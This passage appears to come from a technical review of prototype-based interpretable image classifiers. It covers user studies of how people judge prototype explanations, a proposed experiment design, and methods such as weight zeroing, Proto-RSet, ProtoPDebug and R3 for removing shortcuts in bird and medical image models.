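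Yet in the experiments of Davoodi and colleagues, participants preferred ProtoTree's prototypes to ProtoPool's in 63.5% of direct comparisons. These experiments used different questions and displays from the earlier salience study. Focal similarity gives ProtoPool narrow highlights, which are an advantage when the question is about salience. The ProtoPool that Davoodi and colleagues tested was also poorly trained on cars, reaching only 49.5% accuracy. Neither result shows that ProtoPool's users can judge its predictions better, since the salience study showed participants one photograph at a time and no prediction.

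In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) avoided birds because identifying them requires expert knowledge. Their 15 participants looked instead at prototypes from ten everyday ImageNet classes, such as snowmobiles. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were fully useful for identifying the class. Even for a familiar class like snowmobiles, several of ten patches can show snow. The study is small, but unfamiliar subject matter can't explain its result.

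### Predicting the network's answer

When the same 15 people saw all of a class's prototypes together, they named the class correctly 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose first nodes have little to do with any single class. This task resembles forecasting but is much easier. ProtoPNet's prototypes are pieces of photographs of the class, and some show the entire object, so people might have done well even with random crops.

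Davoodi and colleagues tested forecasting more directly. Participants saw a photograph with the ten most active prototypes, their matches, their relative scores and a number standing for each prototype's class. They then guessed which class number the network had chosen. The table shows how often they were right.

| Network | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
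| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

Two features of the set-up inflate these results. First, the researchers used only photographs for which the network gave the same answer with its top ten prototypes as with all of them, which excluded the cases where ten are not enough. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% with 100 of its 202.

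Second, participants could often find the answer without looking at the birds, by checking which class number appeared most often beside the high scores. The experiment shows that people can follow the arithmetic of most prototype networks, but it doesn't test whether the pictures help. ProtoPool's low score fits this reading, because the display listed three classes for each of its shared prototypes, which made counting harder.

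*DisParQ* (2026) describes a task that participants can't solve by counting. They see a prototype and a new image with four lettered regions, and they choose the region where the model locates that prototype. Each of the 120 participants answered 21 of these questions and 21 about whether a prototype shows one consistent part. A wrong choice shows that the participant interprets the prototype differently from how the model uses it, even if the final prediction is easy to guess.

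### EPIC and ProDG: prototypes for finished networks

Developers can also attach prototypes to a trained classifier without changing its predictions. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, do this by rearranging the numbers that enter the final layer. The original network averages its latent grid into a vector $v$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $A$. EPIC inserts an invertible matrix $U$ and cancels it in the weights:

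$$A v = (A U^{-1})(U v)$$

Each entry of $Uv$, called a channel, serves as a prototype. Users see the five training images that activate the channel most strongly, with a box around the matching region.

EPIC trains only $U$, to make each channel dominate the cells in which it is strongest. The paper calls this dominance purity, which is different from the share of patches that contain the same body part. If such a cell holds (3, 4), its length is 5 and the first channel's purity is 3/5 = 0.6. A rotation can turn the cell into (5, 0) and raise the purity to 1. As with the post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues, other choices of $U$ would explain the same prediction differently.

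Borycki and colleagues ran two user studies, each with 60 participants per dataset. The first resembled HIVE's agreement task. The table compares EPIC with InfoDisent, a related method that replaces a trained network's final layer and can change its predictions.

| Method and photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 8.4 |
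| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 15.5 |
| InfoDisent, birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 |

The researchers conclude that participants recognised correct predictions but struggled to spot wrong ones. The result for birds is worse than this conclusion implies, because participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. The researchers also discarded anyone who gave the same answer to every question. This sensibly removes careless workers, but also people who trusted the network every time, so the true rate of overtrust may be higher.

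In the second study, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and guessed which one it had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on birds, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both results are statistically significant according to the paper, but its test seems to treat all answers as independent even though each person gave many, which exaggerates the certainty.

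The paper lists higher figures on birds for LucidPPN (67.9%), InfoDisent (64.7%), ProtoConcepts (62.1%) and PIP-Net (60.0%), and 51.5% for ProtoPNet, which is no better than chance. Some of these figures probably come from earlier studies with other participants, as the ProtoPNet and GradCAM figures in the first study do. They still contrast usefully with the 96% that ProtoPNet scored when users saw class numbers and scores. How well users forecast depends heavily on how close the rival class is and on what is shown beside the pictures.

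*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for training images. It uses the same kind of matrix, but an image generator called FLUX draws the prototypes. Training adjusts the generator's text inputs until its pictures activate one channel with high purity, and an additional term keeps the pictures for that channel varied. Generated prototypes help if privacy rules prevent a hospital from showing its patients' images.

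The drawback is that a prototype no longer shows a real case. The generator also adds realistic details that the classifier may ignore, whereas the decoded images of Li and colleagues lacked details.

ProDG reports that participants in its user study chose the better of two explanations 73% of the time on ImageNet and less often on birds. The paper compares this with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks differed. ProDG's participants chose between prototypes based on the most strongly activated classes and prototypes based on random classes, which is far easier than telling apart the network's two highest-scoring classes. The paper doesn't state the number of participants, but its p-value would fit about 60 to 70 answers, or about 20 people answering three questions each.

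### What people prefer

Participants in the ProDG study also ranked three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. Borycki and colleagues report average ranks of 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC, where lower is better. They call the 0.10 difference between ProDG and InfoDisent significant, but not the 0.35 difference between ProDG and EPIC. These claims are inconsistent, so the ranking is best treated as undecided.

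*PiPS* (2026), which adds prototypes to networks that label every pixel of an image, collected 26 valid responses about the quality of its explanations. Such ratings can help a developer improve how explanations are displayed, but they can't establish that an explanation is right, because participants can't compare it with the network's computation.

In the HIVE studies, participants stated how accurate a network without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, they required it to be 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for autonomous driving. These averages cover all four methods, including the heatmaps.

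If people acted on these answers, they would gladly accept the loss of accuracy from ProtoPNet's prototype layer, which was 3.5 points or less in the original bird experiments. But the question was hypothetical, and their choice had no consequences. The participants who wanted explanations most for driving had just accepted over half of the wrong predictions they saw. When they learned how they had done, their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, so builders should ask users about their preferences after showing them their results.

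### Experts and whole-image examples

None of these studies set out to test specialists such as ornithologists or radiologists. Kim and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest asking how bird experts would choose between explanation methods. Testing experts could change the results in either direction. An ornithologist might notice a wrong stripe on a matched wing that a novice would overlook. But she might also recognise the species at once and ignore the explanation, or read her own reasons into a vague patch.

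Neither these studies nor the experiment with the Bayesian Case Model compared whole-input prototypes with patch prototypes. ProDG comes closest, because it shows complete synthetic images while EPIC and InfoDisent show crops of real ones. But its channels still respond to regions, and its images differ from the crops in being synthetic as well as complete.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence about whole inputs from a car-racing game. Its prototypes are complete game situations that explain an automatic driver's actions. In a study with two groups of 25 people, the prototypes helped users anticipate when the driver would fail, without raising their reported confidence. In HIVE, by contrast, people trusted too much. The result doesn't show that whole images would also help with bird photographs, because watching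 a driver in a game is very different from looking at photographs.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would compare both kinds of prototype on the same predictions. Researchers could train a KMEx-style classifier and a patch network on the same encoder, then select photographs for which the two networks give the same answer, with half of those answers wrong. Any difference in users' performance would then come from the explanations. Because such photographs are not a typical sample, the researchers should repeat the main task with each network's ordinary predictions.

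Each participant would see one of five displays:

- the predicted species and its probability, without an explanation
- the nearest whole-image prototype, shown as a real photograph
- the patch network's matches, with scores and subtotals
- the same scores and subtotals without pictures
- the patch display with random patches of the predicted species in place of the prototypes

The numbers-only display would show how much of the benefit comes from arithmetic. The random patches would test whether any plausible picture of the species persuades users as much as the real match. A smaller experiment could vary whether users see the complete source photograph beside a patch, to separate the effect of picture size from the effect of the unit that the network compares.

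Half the participants should be experienced birdwatchers and half novices. All would first name the species without help, choosing from a short list with reference pictures, so researchers could measure what the explanation adds. The tasks would cover all four questions.

| Question | Task | Control | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Decide whether two patches show the same feature, and name it | Pairs with low scores, and random pairs from one species | Approval of real matches minus approval of control pairs |
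| Error detection | Accept or reject the prediction, then give a final answer | The display without an explanation | Right predictions accepted minus wrong predictions accepted, and final accuracy |
| Forecasting | Predict whether the answer will change when an editor covers the head or replaces the background | The numbers-only display | Correct forecasts, counted separately for changed and unchanged answers |
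| Preference | Choose a network for a further round, with a bonus for each correct final answer | A more accurate network without explanations | The extra accuracy at which people switch |

The likeness task also works with whole images, but participants would have to name the shared feature without a box marking it. The forecasting task uses edited photographs because a user who can only add up scores will not know what happens when part of the bird is removed. Participants give their preferences last, after they have seen their results.

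Based on the HIVE data, a study would need roughly 150 to 300 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in error detection between two displays. With 50 people per method, HIVE could reliably detect only differences of about 17 to 25 points. At HIVE's rate of $12 an hour, paying 1,500 novices would cost about $4,100 for sessions as long as those in its ProtoPNet studies, or $12,000 for sessions three times as long. Finding enough birdwatchers would be harder, but asking each person more questions would reduce the number needed.

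The researchers should choose their main measure before they collect any data, and they should keep participants who accept every prediction in the analysis. They can identify careless participants with separate questions that have obvious answers. The analysis also has to allow for differences between participants and between photographs, so that 40 answers from one trusting person don't count as 40 independent results.

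If real matches helped people detect errors more than either random patches or numbers alone, the pictures would be worth showing. If whole images worked as well as patches, a builder could choose the simpler network. If people predicted the network's answers well but still accepted the wrong ones, the explanations would be more useful for auditing the network than for making decisions about single photographs.

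## Correcting a model through its prototypes

Prototypes also help auditors check a network before it goes into use. An auditor who finds a prototype that shows background or an artefact can remove that prototype once, and the change applies to every future image.

### Coloured patches and ankle fractures

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion images. Half of the benign images contain colour calibration charts, and none of the malignant ones do. The network reached 94.1% accuracy, but 43 of its prototypes responded to the charts. The researchers used outlines of the charts to find these prototypes. An auditor could also have found them by eye, since only about 120 prototypes affected the predictions.

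Pasting patches into malignant images reduced the share that the network recognised as malignant from 67.0% to 9.1%, which confirmed that it used this shortcut.

Inspection can also show that a network has learned something sensible. The same researchers trained PIP-Net on ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital, labeled only as showing a fracture or not. One prototype consistently located Weber B fractures, the most common type in a standard classification of fibula fractures. It also responded to Weber C fractures, but with lower scores. A few prototypes with small weights responded to soft tissue of no apparent medical relevance. Accuracy was only 77.3%, so clinically meaningful prototypes don't guarantee an accurate network.

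Another ankle prototype responded to casts and splints. These appear in follow-up X-rays, which the researchers had meant to exclude, so the remedy was to clean the data.

These successes are all on two-class tasks. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of 14 labels on chest X-rays, and lists zero for every measure on the other twelve, including accuracy and specificity. A network that always predicted "no" would score above zero on both, so the set-up may explain part of the failure.

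### Setting weights to zero

The simplest correction is to set a prototype's final-layer weights to zero. Nauta and colleagues did this for all patch-related prototypes without retraining. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with pasted patches | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, without patches | 95.6% | 93.8% |
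| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The edit mostly fixed the dangerous error, but overall accuracy fell slightly. A developer who checked only the ordinary test set would have concluded that the edit made the network worse.

Removing a shortcut can leave a model with too little evidence to classify some images. In the hip fracture model, 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to an X-ray view that the hospital takes of immobile patients in the emergency room. Immobility is a strong sign of a broken hip, but the view doesn't show whether the bone is actually broken just by being used. With these prototypes disabled, the network abstained on about half of the images with that view, giving them zero scores. Abstaining is safer than answering based on the view, but someone else then has to read those X-rays.

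The encoder still represents coloured patches after the weights are zeroed, and other prototypes may respond to them. Two results in the table hint at this. After the edit, pasted patches still lowered the recognition of malignant lesions by 3.6 points, and the network still did better on benign images with patches than on those without. Neither result is proof, because a pasted patch may disturb the image in other ways and the benign images with patches may be easier.

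A builder can also retrain the final layer after the deletion. In the master's thesis *Look at this, not that!*, Fobbe (2023) reports that resetting and retraining PIP-Net's final layer reduced the network's reliance on known shortcuts but did not make it focus on medically relevant regions.

### Choosing among equally good networks

Deleting a prototype can reduce accuracy because training tuned the other weights with that prototype in place. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, let the other weights adjust. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that perform about equally well. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps a trained ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes fixed and finds the final-layer weights that keep the training loss below a chosen limit. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

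$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top}H(w-w^*)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The acceptable weights therefore form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. Removing prototype $j$ means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. If there is no such part, the program reports that it can't remove the prototype without exceeding the limit.

Suppose two nearly identical prototypes each have a weight of 1, and $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. Raising the second weight to 1.9 at the same time limits the increase to 0.095. Donnelly and colleagues show a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

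To test the method with people, the researchers added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. Then 31 online participants removed the prototypes that focused on the squares. The researchers used four methods to apply each participant's choices, including ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
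|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Zero, then retrain the final layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Participants took 33.6 minutes on average, so with Proto-RSet they spent most of that time looking at prototypes. They removed 81 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 45, so they evidently disagreed about which ones to remove. The study shows that the method is fast and preserves accuracy, but not that the corrected networks are better on photographs without squares, where one would hope for a gain.

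Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that classifies seven types of skin lesion. They judged ten of its 21 prototypes to be redundant or outside the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as one that could not be removed, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they removed it anyway.

Proto-RSet's warning against deleting a prototype is meant to prevent an unreasonable edit, but it could equally be a sign that the network depends on a shortcut. Proto-RSet measures loss on the training data, where a shortcut works, so it is most likely to block a deletion when the network relies heavily on the shortcut. A builder who gets this warning should find out what the prototype responds to before deciding to keep it.

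### Splitting a mixed prototype

Deletion is too blunt if a prototype combines something useful with something unwanted. *Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, which splits such a prototype in PIP-Net in three steps:

1. It copies the prototype's channel and its final-layer weights.
2. A user sorts the patches that illustrate the prototype into concept A, concept B or "something else".
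3. Training adjusts only the original channel and its copy, so that one responds to A and the other to B, and neither to patches from other prototypes.

PIP-Net's softmax helps with the third step. If the original channel had a 90% share of a cell, it and its copy start with about 47% each, and raising one's share mostly lowers the other's. Afterwards, the method resets the final-layer weights of both channels and trains them briefly.

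In the user study, 54 people each worked on ten prototypes of birds, cars, or cats and dogs, which took them six to ten minutes on average.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between users on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column does not show how common mixed prototypes are, because a program had selected the ten that looked most inconsistent. Participants also rated the results of their own sorting, which may have made their ratings more generous. The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, in which case one split is not enough.

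The evidence for birds is more objective. Automatically splitting ten prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on synthetic birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so it makes sense to split only the prototypes that cause problems.

### ProtoPDebug: keeping a prototype from coming back

If a builder retrains a network after a deletion, it can learn the same shortcut again. ProtoPDebug, by Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, penalises this. The user looks at the training images that activate each prototype most strongly and marks matches as confounded or, optionally, as good. The program cuts out the highlighted region and adds it to a list of forbidden or valid examples, either for one class or for all. Then it retrains the network with two additional costs.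 The forgetting loss is

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ f\in F_y} s(p,f)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ contains the encoded forbidden regions for that class, and $s$ is the similarity score. It penalises the strongest match between any prototype and any forbidden region. A corresponding remembering loss rewards similarity to valid examples. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to mark.

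The first test of ProtoPDebug used five bird species, with coloured squares added to the training photographs of three. One forbidden example per square was enough for it to match a network trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL, the mammogram network, uses a loss that needs the irrelevant pixels marked in each image. It did worse than ProtoPDebug even with every training image marked.

Correcting prototypes that showed real backgrounds took two rounds. After the user rejected tree branches for one species, the network learned a prototype of a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. The user accepted all the prototypes after the second round. The average F1 score across five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. F1 combines how many cases a network finds with how often its detections are right.

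On chest X-rays, ProtoPDebug raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The test images came from different collections than the training images, so this was a realistic test of whether the correction generalises. But the corrected network was still far from useful. If the score refers to the COVID-19 class, labelling every test image positive would give 0.51.

### R3: learning what people like

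R3 uses a model of human preferences instead of having people mark individual prototypes. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to rate activation maps from 1 to 5, mainly by how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. They trained a reward model on 500 rated prototype-photograph pairs. When comparing two maps from other pairs, the model picked the higher-rated one 90% of the time, although the researchers had left out comparisons with nearly equal ratings.

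The correction itself has three steps:

1. Reweighing moves mediocre prototypes towards patches from photographs where their activation maps earn a high reward.
2. Reselection replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches of the same class whose reward exceeds a threshold.
3. Retraining adjusts the whole network with ProtoPNet's usual loss.

The table shows accuracy on birds.

| Encoder | Original ProtoPNet | After steps 1 and 2 | After step 3 |
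|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

Prototypes that people prefer therefore don't help a network that hasn't adapted to them. Retraining restored the accuracy and usually improved it a little. The table doesn't include a ProtoPNet that received the same extra training without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from human feedback.

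The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but the method selects prototypes for high reward. The share of the strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 73% to 87%, which is better evidence of improvement. Some duplicate prototypes remained. The workers rated one photograph at a time, so the reward model can't detect whether a prototype matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another.

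### When the prototype is a whole image

Most of these corrections rely on patch prototypes, which can isolate an artefact. A whole-input prototype of a benign lesion would include the lesion, the surrounding skin and the coloured patch, with one similarity score for all three. An auditor might suspect a problem if most of the benign prototypes contained a coloured patch, but deleting those prototypes would also discard the lesions they represent. In KMEx, each image assigned to one of them would then go to the next nearest prototype, which might also contain a coloured patch.

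Bontempelli and colleagues mention ProSeNets, which use whole sequences as prototypes and let users add, remove or change them. For a shortcut in images, however, it is more reliable to remove the artefact from the training data, or add it equally to every class, and then retrain the encoder than to edit the prototypes.

### Mistaken and hostile feedback

A person may object to a good prototype. The R3 paper warns that ratings can penalise useful features that aren't obvious, such as texture and contrast. A misplaced rectangle can also make a good prototype look like background. Before deleting a prototype, an auditor should look at several of its matches and alter the suspected feature to see whether the score changes.

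Hostile feedback can do more damage. Someone with access to ProtoPDebug could mark the irregular borders of melanomas as artefacts, and the forgetting loss would then train the network to ignore them. Bontempelli and colleagues recommend admitting only trusted annotators, but this does not protect against honest mistakes. Elhadri and colleagues list safeguards against misleading supervision among the field's unsolved problems. Until such safeguards exist, using a second reviewer and keeping a copy of the unedited network are simple precautions.

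Some faults do not appear in any prototype, so an auditor cannot mark them. In the experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, compression artefacts affected the scores, but no prototype displayed them.

### Testing an edited network

The most important measurement is the model's accuracy for each class on images without the shortcut, preferably taken from another source. The builder should also add the artefact to images that lack it, as in the test with pasted patches, and cover it in images that have it.

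An evaluation should count abstentions separately, or its results will omit the X-rays that the hip network leaves unclassified. For comparison, deleting the same number of randomly chosen prototypes shows how much of any loss in performance comes from having fewer prototypes.

It is also worth training a small classifier to detect the artefact from the scores of the remaining prototypes alone. If the classifier succeeds, the final layer can still use the shortcut, and later retraining may bring it back. After each retraining, the builder should check that the deleted weights are still zero and inspect the prototypes again, since a prototype showing a chain may have replaced the one showing the branch.
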